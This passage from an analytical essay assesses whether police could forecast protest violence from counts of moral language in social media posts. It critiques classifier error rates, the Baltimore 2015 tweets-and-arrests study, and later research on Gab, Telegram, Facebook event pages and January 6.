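Mformer has the best score on the ordinary tweets but scores close to chance on the last two sets. Word lists are no more consistent. Burton and colleagues found that lists that scored 83.2% by the same measure on tweets about #MeToo, the movement against sexual harassment, scored 51.7% on a collection of hate speech.

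The gain over word lists looks modest in work in progress by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) tested several tools against human labels on whether a tweet was moral at all. Mformer was right for 76% of tweets, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano for 72%, and two versions of the Moral Foundations Dictionary for 68% and 70%. When the tools had to name the kind of moral language, the oldest dictionary did best, at 55%, followed by Mformer at 53%, GPT-4.1-nano at 46% and MoralBERT, another fine-tuned model, at 26%. Mformer's 76% is not directly comparable with the 89% in the Baltimore study, because the tweets and labels differ.

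Claude Sonnet 4 missed 68% of the tweets about loyalty in *The Moral Gap* and 20% in *Beyond Human Judgment*, two papers by Skórski and Landowska that tested it on the same collection of tweets. Much of the difference probably comes from how each paper decided which tweets were about loyalty. *The Moral Gap* counted a tweet if any one coder had marked it so, which gave the model many doubtful cases to miss. *Beyond Human Judgment* used a statistical model to estimate the most likely label from all the coders' answers, giving more weight to reliable coders. An analyst can therefore change how many tweets the same software appears to miss by changing how disagreements between coders are settled.

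In *Beyond Human Judgment*, language models usually ranked among the top quarter of human coders at recognizing single foundations. They did less well at judging whether a post had any moral content, which is what the forecasting proposal needs. The three models' accuracy, averaged across moral and non-moral posts, was 68% to 77% on tweets, compared with 72% for the average coder, and 62% to 74% on Reddit comments, compared with 75%. These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle sarcasm and quotation better. But no model can agree with all the coders, because they disagree with one another a third of the time.

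### Accurate labels and a wrong total

When software counts moral posts, its mistakes on single posts cancel out over thousands of them only if it wrongly includes about as many posts as it wrongly leaves out. If moral posts are rare, it usually wrongly includes far more than it leaves out.

Moral content is rare in everyday posts and conversation. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, found it in 2.2% of about 112,000 Facebook posts and 4.7% of recorded snippets of conversation, although people guessed that about a fifth of their conversations touched on morality. Suppose the police collect all public posts from the city, as Mooijman and Hoover did, that 2.2% of them are moral, and that the police use the fine-tuned detector from *The Moral Gap*, which missed 17.6% of moral tweets and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the others.

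| | Ordinary hour | Thursday evening |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 2,200 | 9,800 |
| Posts that are really moral (2.2%) | 48 | 216 |
| Moral posts the detector finds | 40 | 178 |
| Other posts it wrongly flags | 161 | 719 |
| Count the police see | 201 | 897 |

These figures are almost the same as those that set off the alert in the hospital example, but the share of moral posts hasn't changed, and people may just have been posting about a power cut. Four out of five posts in the police's count are false alarms, even though the detector labels 92% of all posts correctly. The problem didn't show up in the test collection because about 79% of its tweets counted as moral, judging from the published error rates, so nearly all the flagged tweets were moral.

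Dividing by the total number of posts would remove this false alarm, but not one caused by a change of subject, because the detector's error rates vary with what people are discussing. When Skórski and Landowska trained their detector on Reddit comments and used it on tweets, it wrongly flagged 18.9% of non-moral posts and missed 23.8% of moral ones. If Thursday's conversation shifted to a subject that produced the same error rates, the detector would flag about 444 of 2,200 posts as moral, more than double the usual count, even though the true number stayed at 48.

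*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) recommends a standard correction. People label a random sample of the posts, and the analyst calculates the software's average error on that sample and subtracts it from the total. In the ordinary hour, this reduces 201 to about 48. But last month's correction would turn Thursday's 444 into about 290, so the police would have to label a new sample that evening.

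The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. Halterman and Keith restrict their argument to categories for which a full written definition leads to one correct label, and they expect two experts using such a definition to agree almost perfectly. Coders deciding whether a tweet is moral agree far less than that, so the correction would make the software's results match, on average, the judgments of whichever people did the labelling.

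Halterman and Keith show that even the word "protest" needs this care by comparing its definitions in four event datasets. ACLED does not count an event as a protest if the protesters are violent, while the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes such events. The sentence "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" would get different labels in the two datasets, each correct under its own rules. Someone who looked for violent protesters among ACLED's protests would find none. A human coder would have asked how to label such cases, but a language model will answer the prompt "Classify as protest: yes/no" without flagging the ambiguity.

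Halterman and Keith simulated a study of how protests affect an outcome such as votes, to see what happens when a definition is missing a rule. Peaceful protests had a small positive effect and violent ones a large negative effect, but the definition of protest did not mention violence. They repeated the simulation 250 times with 1,000 expert labels and 10,000 machine labels. The estimates were wrong however accurate the machine was, even after correction, and greater accuracy only brought the wrong estimates closer together. A police force could make the same mistake by leaving "moral" undefined in the language it measures or "violent protest" undefined in the events it forecasts.

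### What else moves the count

The count can also change with who posts and how the platform works. A hospital closure may matter most to old people, many of whom aren't on the platform, and the people who post most may live elsewhere. Burton and colleagues list other sources of distortion in social media data, including automated accounts, restricted access and the platforms' secret ranking algorithms. A hundred automated accounts that each post once every ten minutes would add 600 posts an hour, nearly enough to raise the usual 200 to 900.

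Changes in data access can abruptly change the count of moral language. Twitter, now called X, ended free access to its data in 2023, and an analyst who has to switch to a smaller or differently chosen sample will see a jump or fall unrelated to events in the city. Counts also drift more slowly. *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (2026) cites research showing that moral language on Twitter and Reddit increased between 2012 and 2023, faster than in traditional media, so an alert threshold set in 2015 would be crossed more often today.

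Language affects both the human labels and the machine's errors. For *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled the moral emotions in the titles and preview images of YouTube news videos. Agreement was 0.75 for Korean videos and 0.53 for American ones, perhaps because Korean previews often have captions that make the emotion plain. After fine-tuning, the same model got 90% of labels right in Korean and 80% in English. In a city where people post in two languages, the count could rise just because more people were using the language that produces more false alarms. Dialect may cause the same problem within a language. A word list that treats "sick" as a term of disgust will produce false alarms when speakers use it to mean excellent.

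### Moral contagion

The most debated influence on the count is moral contagion, the tendency of moral posts to spread further than others. William Brady and colleagues reported in 2017 that each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets. *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* (Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, 2020) attributes this spread to people's motives for sharing, the way moral content captures attention, and the design of the platforms.

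Burton and colleagues got the same result from the original tweets. But when they applied the method to six other collections, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two, and in the #MeToo tweets they predicted less. The researchers then tested a deliberately absurd theory, "XYZ contagion", by counting the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. Tweets with more of these letters tended to be shared more in four of the six collections, and in five the letters predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words on their own. Using the same tweets, the researchers could make the moral effect positive, negative or insignificant by changing which other factors they controlled for and how many of the most shared tweets they left out. They concluded that correlations in large collections of posts are weak evidence for moral contagion, not that it is unreal.

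Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They published an analysis plan, then repeated the original study on 849,266 messages and found 15% more sharing per word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and estimated an effect of 12%, with a confidence interval from 6% to 19%. (*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, gives 13% from another version of the abstract.) These results make it unlikely that the original finding was a fluke of its three topics, and publishing the plan first limited the freedom to choose a convenient analysis. But the new evidence is still of the kind that Burton and colleagues distrust.

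Brady and Van Bavel (2025), in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, ran five experiments with 2,498 people and found that adding moral-emotional wording to a political message made people more willing to share it. So the wording seems to cause some sharing, at least in what people say they would share.

Researchers have not settled how much moral language increases sharing outside the laboratory. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect in nine datasets with both a word list and a language model. For #MeToo, moral content was associated with less sharing when they used the word list, but with nearly twice as much when they used the model. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals. The effect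 was weaker for problems of governance, and could reverse once the analysis accounted for a few very active users.

For a police force, contagion means that the count can rise without anyone changing their mind. The words alone have too small an effect to explain a big jump. At 12% more shares per word, a post with two such words gets about 25% more shares. Ranking algorithms and famous accounts can increase sharing much more. If the software counts reposts, one angry post shared 700 times in an hour would raise the count from 200 to 900. Angry posts also draw replies. Park and colleagues found that news videos condemning someone's morals got more views, likes and comments, with the largest effect on comments, and many of those comments will be moral posts too. Some people share for social standing. In Brady and Van Bavel's experiments, people who shared moral-emotional messages looked more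 loyal to their own party.

Mooijman and Hoover could reply that amplification matters to their theory, since a feed full of furious posts can produce moral convergence. But then the count measures what residents are seeing, and is weak evidence of how many have come to regard the closure as a moral wrong. Counting authors separately from reposts would help, because 700 people writing their own posts is much stronger evidence than one post with 700 shares. Even then, some of the 700 will have held the same view for years and posted on Thursday because others were posting.

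## The Baltimore study: moral tweets and arrests in 2015

A count of moral posts can be useful to police if it reliably rises before violence, even if it is wrong about individual posts and the people who wrote them. Claim 3 is that the count did reliably rise before violence in past protests. The best-known evidence comes from Baltimore, where Mooijman and Hoover compared tweets with arrests hour by hour.

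The researchers chose Baltimore because the protests over Freddie Gray's death lasted for weeks and had both peaceful and violent periods. They collected 18 million tweets from all the cities that held a protest over Gray's death, but used arrest figures from Baltimore alone. They used media coverage of the Baltimore protests to label 27 days, of which 12 had no protest, 11 had a peaceful protest and 4 had a violent one.

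The paper gives its dates as 4 December 2015 to 5 August 2015, which puts the end before the start. Somebody probably misread the American dates 4/12 and 5/8, which mean 12 April and 8 May. That period is 27 days long and fits the paper's graphs, which cover April and May.

### Moral tweets on violent and peaceful days

The classifier marked an average of 8,188 tweets a day per moral foundation, averaged across all five. The total number of tweets marked as moral could therefore have been up to five times higher, at about 41,000 a day. That would be at most about 6% of the roughly 670,000 tweets posted daily.

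The table compares protest days with days that had no protest. A value of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval.

| | Peaceful protest (11 days) | Violent protest (4 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral tweets | 1.12 times (0.84 to 1.48) | 1.88 times (1.27 to 2.77) |
| Moral tweets per 1,000 tweets | 1.03 times | 1.77 times |
| All tweets | 1.07 times | 1.08 times |

People posted nearly twice as many moral tweets on days with violent protests as on days without protests (1.88 times), with no clear rise on days with peaceful protests (1.12 times). Police usually know that a protest is coming, so comparing violent with peaceful protest days is more useful to them. By these estimates, people posted about 1.7 times as many moral tweets on violent days as on peaceful ones (1.88 ÷ 1.12).

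In their introduction, Mooijman and Hoover write that a rise in moral language precedes violent protest. The daily figures don't establish that order, because the total for a violent day includes tweets from before, during and after the violence, so the researchers used hourly data to find out which came first.

### The Granger test step by step

Mooijman and Hoover ran a Granger test on the 15 protest days, or 360 hours, to check whether adding earlier moral tweets improved a prediction of arrests based on earlier arrests alone.

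1. They took the logarithm of each hour's count of moral tweets and standardized it, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The result, M, is 0 in an average hour and 1 in an hour one standard deviation above it.
2. They worked out how far back to look, and settled on two hours.
3. They added a third hour because both series drifted. Two series that climb for a week and then fall will look related even if they have nothing to do with each other. In a procedure devised by the econometricians Hiro Toda and Taku Yamamoto, the extra hour absorbs the drift, and the test then ignores its coefficient.
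4. They fitted an equation for arrests, which in outline is:

 log of expected arrests in hour t+1 = a + (effect of arrests in the last three hours) + (effect of arrests at the same hour the day before) + c₁M(t) + c₂M(t−1) + c₃M(t−2)

5. They tested whether c₁ and c₂ were both zero, as they would be if earlier tweets added nothing to the arrest record.

The test statistic was 17.5. If c₁ and c₂ were zero, the probability of a value at least that large would be e^(−17.5/2), or about 0.0002. The researchers then swapped the two series to see whether earlier arrests helped predict moral tweets. The statistic was 6.4, which gives a probability of e^(−6.4/2), or about 0.04. Each series therefore helped predict the other.

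The evidence is stronger that tweets predict arrests than that arrests predict tweets. This doesn't mean the effect of tweets on arrests is larger, because a p-value depends on the precision of an estimate as well as its size. The test also doesn't show whether more moral tweets went with more arrests or fewer.

### The size of the effect

Mooijman and Hoover measured the effect with a second kind of model, which predicts arrests in the next hour from earlier arrests and the average of M over the previous four hours. In the version that lets the effect differ from day to day, the coefficient is 0.24. Because the model uses the logarithm of arrests, a one-unit rise in M multiplies expected arrests by e^0.24, or about 1.27.

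The police made an average of 3.10 arrests an hour, so a one-unit rise takes the expected number to about 3.9. The interval for the coefficient runs from 0.07 to 0.44, so the multiplier could be from about 1.07 to 1.55, and the expected number of arrests from 3.3 to 4.8.

The hourly count of moral tweets averaged 406.5, with a standard deviation of 418.9. If the counts followed a log-normal distribution, a lopsided pattern common in data like these, a one-unit rise in M would mean about 2.3 times as many moral tweets. The jump from 200 to 900 posts in the hospital example would be about 1.8 units. If the higher level lasted four hours and the town behaved like Baltimore, the model would predict about 1.5 times as many arrests in the next hour, or 4.7 instead of 3.1.

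The effect also varied between days, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.16 in the daily coefficients. If the coefficients are normally distributed around 0.24, more moral tweets would be associated with fewer arrests on about one protest day in fifteen.

The model also covers only the next hour. In the hospital example, the alert comes on Thursday and the march is on Saturday, and the Baltimore study did not test for a link across a two-day gap.

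Some accounts of the study get these results wrong. According to Rice Business, every "single-unit increase in moral tweets" over four hours brought "a .25 corresponding increase in arrests". Most readers would take that to mean one more arrest for every four moral tweets. At that rate, an average hour, with about 400 moral tweets, would have produced about 100 arrests, but the police made three. The unit is one standard deviation of the logarithm of the number of moral tweets, and the effect is a percentage increase in the expected number of arrests.

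Rice Business also writes that the number of tweets hardly differed between violent and peaceful days, but it wrongly describes them as tweets about Gray's death. The study counted all tweets from the selected cities, on any subject, so it did not test whether ordinary discussion of his death rose before violence.

Researchers have also described the Baltimore study inaccurately or incompletely. *Mapping Moral Valence of Tweets Following the Killing of George Floyd* (2021) states that moral language in the study predicted "the number of violent demonstrations", which the study did not count. Decety and colleagues correctly describe the link between moral tweets and later arrests but omit the link between arrests and later moral tweets.

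### Arrests in place of violence

The study used arrest counts from the city's open data portal as a proxy for violence. The current version of the dataset, Baltimore City's *BPD Arrests*, covers arrests by the city's police department and is not limited to protests. The average of 3.10 arrests an hour is about 74 a day, and some of those will have been for offenses unrelated to the protests, such as shoplifting or drunk driving.

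Routine arrests of this kind mostly add noise, which makes a real link harder to find, so they can't easily explain why the researchers found one. Police decisions are a bigger problem, because the same shocking video can lead people to tweet and police to deploy extra officers. Baltimore also imposed a night-time curfew from 28 April to 3 May, which made it an offence to be outside, and the hourly total counts an arrest for breaking the curfew the same as an arrest for arson.

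The researchers call arrests an imperfect proxy for violence but defend using them because the data let them follow events hour by hour. Co-author Morteza Dehghani also told Gizmodo that violence at protests can break out between protesters and counter-protesters, not just between protesters and police. That is true, but police also decide whom to arrest after those fights, so his point doesn't make arrests a better proxy.

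### Tweets about violence already under way

Arrests also come later than the violence that leads to them, and this is the most serious problem for claim 3. Suppose a crowd starts smashing shop windows at five o'clock. By a quarter past, people are tweeting that it is a disgrace, or that the city had it coming. The police take two hours to regain control of the street and make most of their arrests at seven. In the hourly data, moral tweets would rise well before arrests, and the Granger test would show that tweets predict arrests, even though all of those tweets were reactions to violence that had already begun.

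Adding earlier arrests to the equation doesn't solve this, because the arrest record at six o'clock doesn't yet include arrests for the broken windows. Mooijman and Hoover averaged the tweets over four hours partly because the delay between violence and arrest varies. Averaging makes the model less sensitive to the exact delay, but it can't show whether the violence came before or after the tweets, and the Baltimore result would look much the same either way.

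Joe Hoover, who ran the tweet analysis, told Gersema that it can be difficult to control observational data well enough to draw reliable conclusions, so the team added surveys. The surveys asked about attitudes to a different protest two years later, so they can't establish the order of events in Baltimore. A timed record of the violence there could. Li and colleagues later built that kind of record for the attack on the US Capitol, using video.

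### Tweets from other cities

Mooijman and Hoover's hourly models used a pooled count of moral tweets from all the selected cities to predict arrests in Baltimore. People tweeting from other cities couldn't take part in violence there, so the count is a weak measure of how strongly the people on Baltimore's streets had moralized the issue. In one of the tweets that Gersema gives as an example, marked as fairness and loyalty, the writer asks why opponents answer complaints about police brutality by talking about "black on black crime". Anyone in the country could have written it, whether or not there was violence that day.

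The researchers could answer that national tweets matter for moral convergence, because protesters in Baltimore read them too. But the pooled count would not help police tell which city should expect trouble. If it rose sharply one evening, police in every city with a protest over Gray's death would get the same warning.

### Counts and rates

The objection that Mooijman and Hoover answer best is that their count of moral tweets, unlike the share of tweets that are moral, also rises when people tweet more about everything. The choice of measure makes little difference to the daily comparison. As the table shows, the total number of tweets was only 7% or 8% higher on protest days, and the moral share rose almost as much as the count on violent days.

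Their answer doesn't carry over to the hourly models, which use counts. The number of tweets changes far more over a day than between days, since most people sleep at night. Arrests also follow a daily rhythm, which the researchers found in their data and tried to remove by including the number of arrests at the same hour the day before. But with only about three arrests in an average hour, the previous day's number is a rough guide to what is normal for that time of day. The last four hours of tweets might improve on it simply because their number reflects the time of day, in which case tweets on unrelated topics would predict arrests as well.

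It is unknown whether this happened in Baltimore, but it would be easy to check. Burton and colleagues exposed a similar weakness in research on moral contagion by counting the letters X, Y and Z in tweets. A similar check here could rerun the hourly model with all tweets, or with tweets about an irrelevant subject, to see whether the moral tweets predict arrests any better.

### Four violent days in one city

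The daily result depends on four violent days. If one of them had an exceptional number of moral tweets, perhaps because of national television coverage of the fires, it could account for much of the difference. The hourly analysis has 360 data points, but they all come from the same 15 protest days in one city. Hours on the same day share news, weather and police tactics, so they provide far less independent information than 360 unrelated observations would.

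Mooijman and Hoover call their results suggestive because the period was short, the social media data were noisy and the prediction intervals were wide. They do not include among these reasons that they never tested the model on days they had not used to fit it. The predictions in their graph of predicted and observed arrests are for the same hours they used to fit the model, although the graph looks like a forecast. They nevertheless write that moral tweets can help to predict when future protests will take on the features that lead to more arrests. To support that claim, they would have had to fit the model to some of the protest days and predict arrests on the others, or better still, predict arrests in another city.

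### Funding and replication

The US Army Research Laboratory, which sponsored the study, was also funding other research on protest at the time. Vice's *Pentagon Wants to Predict Anti-Trump Protests Using Social Media Surveillance* describes a separate study from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where two of the Baltimore authors worked. That study looked for signs of coming protests in tweets about the 2016 presidential election. Tom Moyer, a spokesman for the laboratory, told Vice that it funds a wide range of science without endorsing every conclusion, and that research on networks could help countries plan disaster relief. The funding indicates that the military was interested in forecasting protest at home, but it is no reason to distrust the Baltimore figures.

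Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis or direct replication of the Baltimore tweet study in the eight years since it came out. Mooijman and Hoover put their code and data online, so other researchers could try the hourly model with a better control for the time of day. Starting again from the tweets would be harder, because Twitter's rules allowed Mooijman and Hoover to share only the tweets' ID numbers, not their text. To classify the tweets with a newer model, or to pick out the ones from Baltimore, a researcher would have to retrieve them from the platform, and some will have been deleted by now.

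## Later studies of online language and protest violence

The Baltimore study could not show whether moral tweets came before violence or only before arrests. Researchers have since compared online posts with later events in other settings, and some had better evidence on this point, such as video of the violence or posts that all dated from before the protest. But few of them counted moral words. Most scored posts for hostility, grievance, group pride, support for a movement, arguments with opponents, or positive and negative feeling. These overlap with moral language, but a link between negative feeling and violence, for example, supports claim 3 only indirectly.

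### Hateful replies and calls for violence

*Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media*, the largest of the studies that counted moral words, examines online hate speech. Researchers collected the 691,234 original tweets that 532 members of the US Congress, 635 people from television news and 219 activists posted in 2021, along with about 35.5 million replies. They counted moral words with a word list and trained a classifier to label each reply as hateful or not.

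Each extra moral word in a tweet was associated with 10.76% higher odds of a hateful reply for politicians, 14.70% for people in television news and 16.48% for activists. The difference for any one tweet is small because hateful replies are rare. On average, 3.26% of the replies to a politician's tweet were hateful, so one more moral word would raise the share to about 3.6%, or one more hateful reply in every 300. Purely emotional words made almost no difference.

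The researchers tested this link more thoroughly than Mooijman and Hoover tested theirs. They repeated the test that Burton and colleagues had used to challenge moral contagion, and found that the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet predicted almost nothing about its replies. They also tried the model on tweets they had not used to fit it, and it explained 1.22 to 1.55 times as much of the variation as a model without moral words.

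The main weakness is that the primary model did not account for a tweet's topic, though it did account for the writer and for the tweet's length, complexity and emotional words. A tweet about abortion will probably contain moral words and draw abuse however the writer phrases it. The hate classifier was also mediocre. Its accuracy, averaged across hateful and harmless replies, was 70%, and guessing would give 50%.

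The hate in this study came from people replying to moral tweets and was aimed at the people who posted them. If the same holds for the hospital march, an organiser who calls the closure unjust may receive abuse for it, and police who treated her posts as a warning sign would be watching someone they might need to protect.

*The (moral) language of hate* examined moral language and hostility in posts on Gab, a social network with few rules that attracts far-right users. People labelled 27,655 posts, and classifiers trained on those labels then scored about 4.2 million posts by nearly 60,000 users. The odds that a post called for violence were about 53 times higher when it used the language of harm. Part of this link is close to true by definition, since someone who calls for violence is endorsing harm.

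Even on a far-right site, the model estimated that a typical user's post had about a 0.09% chance of calling for violence if it contained no moral language, and about a 4.5% chance if it was about harm. Language about unfairness roughly halved the odds of a call for violence, and people protesting against a hospital closure would use a lot of that language. The moral words and the call for violence were in the same post, so the study can't show that moral language gives early warning of such calls.

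### Sharing a petition and signing it

Writing an angry post takes little effort and may not lead to any other action. In *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media*, Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2026) compared angry posts with one such action, signing a petition. They analysed 1,286,442 posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions on change.org, and looked at which posts people liked and reposted and which petitions they signed.

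Posts that expressed more outrage got more likes and reposts, which were associated with more signatures. But among petitions that had received similar attention, those promoted with more outrage had fewer signatures. Posts that emphasised people's power to act, their group identity or helping others did not get more likes or reposts, yet their petitions collected more signatures.

These are correlations, and people may share a petition because it already has many signatures. In that case, adjusting for shares to compare petitions with similar attention could distort the link between outrage and signing. Signing a petition is also peaceful, and someone too angry to bother with one might still throw a stone. However, the result does weaken the assumption that a surge of outrage reflects greater readiness to act. In the hospital example, people who wrote about standing together might be more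 likely to turn up on Saturday than people who wrote the angriest posts.

### From posts to protests

Kane (2025), in *The Intensity of Social Media Messages and Right-Wing Collective Action*, studied whether people took part in right-wing activity. Kane used a large language model to score transcripts of videos from Parler, a social network popular with the American right, for how intensely they expressed hostility to other groups, claims of injustice against conservatives, negative emotions and violence. After allowing for demographic differences and the influence of nearby counties, Kane found that US counties with more intense videos had higher rates of right-wing activity.

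Of the four features, claims of injustice are the closest to moral language, but the other three also predicted activity, so the result doesn't single out moral judgement. The outcome was how often the right mobilised, and a county can have many rallies without anyone getting hurt. Kane argues that intense content moves people who are already primed to act. But a county with many committed activists might produce more intense videos and more rallies even if the videos moved no one.

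*From Posts to Pavement, or Vice Versa?* (Yan, Chiang and Lin, 2024), the study closest to the Baltimore setting, found nearly the opposite of what the forecasting proposal assumes. It examined 108,443 Facebook posts and 1,406 Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020. The researchers classified posts by whether their framing agreed with each side's perspective. When online support for the movement was higher, there were fewer confrontational protests and less property damage in the following days.

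Yan and colleagues measured support for the movement rather than moral language, but supportive posts would very often condemn the killing or the police. A detector of moral language would probably count most of them. If so, a rise in the count that summer could have preceded calmer days, and a warning of violence based on it would have been wrong.

The result could also arise without online support calming anyone. Confrontations may have been most common soon after the killing and then died down while supportive posts continued, so that online support preceded quieter protests. The researchers also found more online support for the protesters after confrontations.

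### Rival groups on Facebook event pages

Some protest violence breaks out between opposing groups, who may already have argued online. Gallacher's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Online Intergroup Conflict* (2021), examined 25 right-wing marches or rallies that met a counter-protest between October 2015 and October 2017, 20 in the United Kingdom and 5 in the United States. Gallacher and two co-authors also published the study as *Online Engagement Between Opposing Political Protest Groups via Social Media* (2021).

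Gallacher collected 73,632 comments from public Facebook pages that both sides had set up for these events. The study handles time order better than the Baltimore one because Gallacher discarded every comment posted after the planned start of the event. Violence on the day could not have prompted the remaining comments, although violence at earlier events could have.

A neural network classified each comment as addressed to the writer's own side or to opponents, and agreed with human coders on 89% of a test set. Gallacher used news reports, photographs, videos and police statements to judge whether each event had turned violent.

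Comments addressed to opponents made up 28% of the conversation before violent events and 15% before peaceful ones. They were ruder than other comments, and the exchanges were short, averaging 2.6 comments in a row. The amount of contact between the sides predicted violence better than tone did, and neither the rudeness of the conversation nor how positive or negative it was improved the prediction.

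Gallacher estimated that each extra percentage point of contact multiplied the odds of violence by 1.46. At that rate, ten more points would raise an even chance of violence to 98%. Such a steep rise suggests that 25 events are too few for a precise estimate. The standard error implies a multiplier between about 1.07 and 2.0, and at 1.07 the same ten points would raise an even chance to only 66%.

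A second result is more fragile. Software scored each comment from 1 to 7 on how far it recognised and connected different points of view. In the model, lower scores were associated with more violence. But every event scored between 1.13 and 1.39, and violent and peaceful events had almost the same average (1.27 and 1.25). The link appears only after adjusting for contact between the groups.

Gallacher chose the best combination of predictors using the same 25 events and did not test it on others. For ethical reasons, Gallacher kept no names, so no one can tell whether the people who argued online were the ones who fought. A terrorist attack could have provoked both the arguments and the fights. Gallacher suggests treating online arguments as a measure of the hostility between two groups, which becomes physical when they meet. A forecaster using this measure would need to read only the pages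 for a particular march and its counter-protest, not a whole city's posts.

### The Proud Boys on Telegram

*Keep Your Heads Held High Boys!* (Bailard, Tromble and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of which messages precede violence. It covers one group, the Proud Boys, an American far-right men's group known for street fights. The researchers collected 514,368 messages from 92 public channels linked to the group on the messaging app Telegram, covering 31 months from January 2020.

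Students labelled 12,189 messages by hand, and a language model trained on those labels classified the rest. The researchers distinguished three kinds of message:

- grievances, which name a problem or blame someone for it
- calls to action, which propose what to do about it
- solidarity messages, which express pride, boost morale or appeal to shared values.

For offline data, they took events involving the Proud Boys from the ACLED dataset and counted 59 as violent and 287 as nonviolent protests. They then ran Granger tests like those in the Baltimore study, but by week instead of by hour. The p-values in the table are from tests of whether messages in the previous two weeks improved the prediction of violent events.

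| Kind of message | Average share of a week's messages | p-value using the share | p-value using the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance | 34% | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Call to action | 12% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Solidarity | 9% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Violence was more likely after grievances and solidarity messages took up a larger share of the conversation. Calls to action did not predict violence, but Bailard and colleagues note that people tend to issue them in private or encrypted channels, which their data did not include. None of the three kinds of message predicted nonviolent protests.

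A rise in the number of grievances was not a warning sign either, but a rise in their share of messages was. The weekly total ranged from 356 to 49,228 messages, so the number of grievances probably depended mostly on how busy the channels were. The alert in the hospital example also uses a count, the measure that failed for grievances.

Bailard and colleagues connect their results to Mooijman and Hoover's theory. They suggest that grievances supply the moral justification for violence and that solidarity messages create moral convergence by showing members that others share their values. This explanation fits the Charlottesville surveys, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing their results, and they did not score messages for moral language. Their closest category was a subtype of grievance, claims that the group had suffered an injustice, and its link to violence was weaker (p =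 0.07).

The statistical evidence is also modest. Of the 24 main tests, four gave p-values below 0.05, the lowest being 0.02, and chance alone would produce about one such result. The researchers repeated part of the analysis with 53 channels that named a region, comparing their messages with violence in the same state. Solidarity messages still predicted violence, but grievances did not, and the model explained only 0.3% of the variation.

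Nonviolent Proud Boys protests were a simpler and better predictor of violent events four weeks later (p = 0.001). Solidarity messages also became more common after nonviolent protests, so Bailard and colleagues propose a cycle in which a peaceful march gives members something to celebrate online, and the celebration makes violence more likely. However, they estimate that solidarity messages account for only 8% of the link between the earlier protests and the later violence. A list of the group's marches would therefore have given most of the same warning without anyone reading its messages.

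### January 6 in five-minute intervals

Li and colleagues used the most direct record of violence, the videos of the attack on the US Capitol described earlier. They compared the violence in each five-minute interval with Donald Trump's 16 tweets, 7,550 tweets with the hashtag #StopTheSteal, and the length of the cheers during speeches at the rally beforehand, all from the same day.

Li, King and Uzzi (2024), in *Quantifying social media predictors of violence*, measured the sentiment of tweets, not their moral content, using VADER, a tool that scores the positive and negative words in a text. Trump's tweet "Get smart Republicans. FIGHT!" had a negative score of 0.389, although it contains no moral judgement. His tweet accusing states of certifying "fraudulent numbers", which is a moral accusation, scored only 0.149.

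The researchers ran Granger tests that looked back ten minutes. Trump's tweets and the cheering during his speech predicted both violence and weapon use, while cheers for the other speakers predicted neither. Negative #StopTheSteal tweets also predicted violence and weapon use, and more weapons in one interval also predicted more negative tweets afterwards.

Li and colleagues estimate that a change in the sentiment of Trump's tweets raised the violence score by about 30 points for ten minutes and the weapons score by about 50 points for 15 minutes. The least serious violent act scored 500 points, so a rise of 30 corresponds to a six-percentage-point increase in the chance of a shove in the next interval.

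To test whether gaps in the footage could explain the results, the researchers repeated the analysis 200 times, each time with a random 5% of the videos removed, and the findings held. A harder problem is that they studied only one riot. The day has 288 five-minute intervals, but they all belong to a single escalation and decline. Trump's speech ended at 13:11, just as the violence reached its first peak, so the cheering would have come shortly before the violence even if it had influenced nobody. The hashtag tweets also included posts by people who were only commenting, one of whom repeated a claim that the protesters were left-wing activists in disguise.

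Li and colleagues suggest that reducing a leader's posts during a riot might help calm it, though they did not test this. Their suggestion points to a narrower kind of monitoring, in which police follow one influential person's public statements. A warning of 10 to 15 minutes could help commanders move officers already at the scene, but not plan for a march days ahead.

### Which came first

Offline events change what people write, sometimes within hours. *Reclaim the Beach* studied 104 supporters and 872 opponents of a 2019 far-right rally at St Kilda beach in Australia who discussed it on Twitter. During the rally, both sides became angrier, used more language that set the other side apart, and had more contact with each other. Their moral views differed sharply, and a single count of moral words would have hidden that difference.

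A single large event can produce almost all the moral language in a collection of tweets. *Mapping Moral Valence of Tweets Following the Killing of George Floyd* covers 36,282 tweets about Black Lives Matter from the Los Angeles area, posted between February and August 2020. Nearly all the tweets with a moral word came after the killing on 25 May. The researchers' method linked words such as "protest", "riot" and "arrested" to the authority foundation. If a word list includes these words, tweets that only report a riot will raise the count of moral language.

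Online speech and offline violence can also influence each other over a longer period. In another part of the thesis, Gallacher found that hate speech on Gab increased after attacks by Islamist extremists and also preceded far-right violence.

The table compares the studies that tested time order against events offline.

| Study | What researchers measured online | Outcome offline | Order in time | Gap |
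|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mooijman and Hoover | Moral language | Arrests | Each preceded the other | Hours |
| Yan and colleagues | Support for the protesters | Property damage and confrontations | Support preceded fewer confrontations; confrontations preceded more support | Days |
| Gallacher | Comments addressed to opponents | Violence at the event | Comments came first, by design | Up to the start of the event |
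| Bailard and colleagues | Grievance and solidarity | Violent events | Messages preceded violence; peaceful protests preceded solidarity messages | Weeks |
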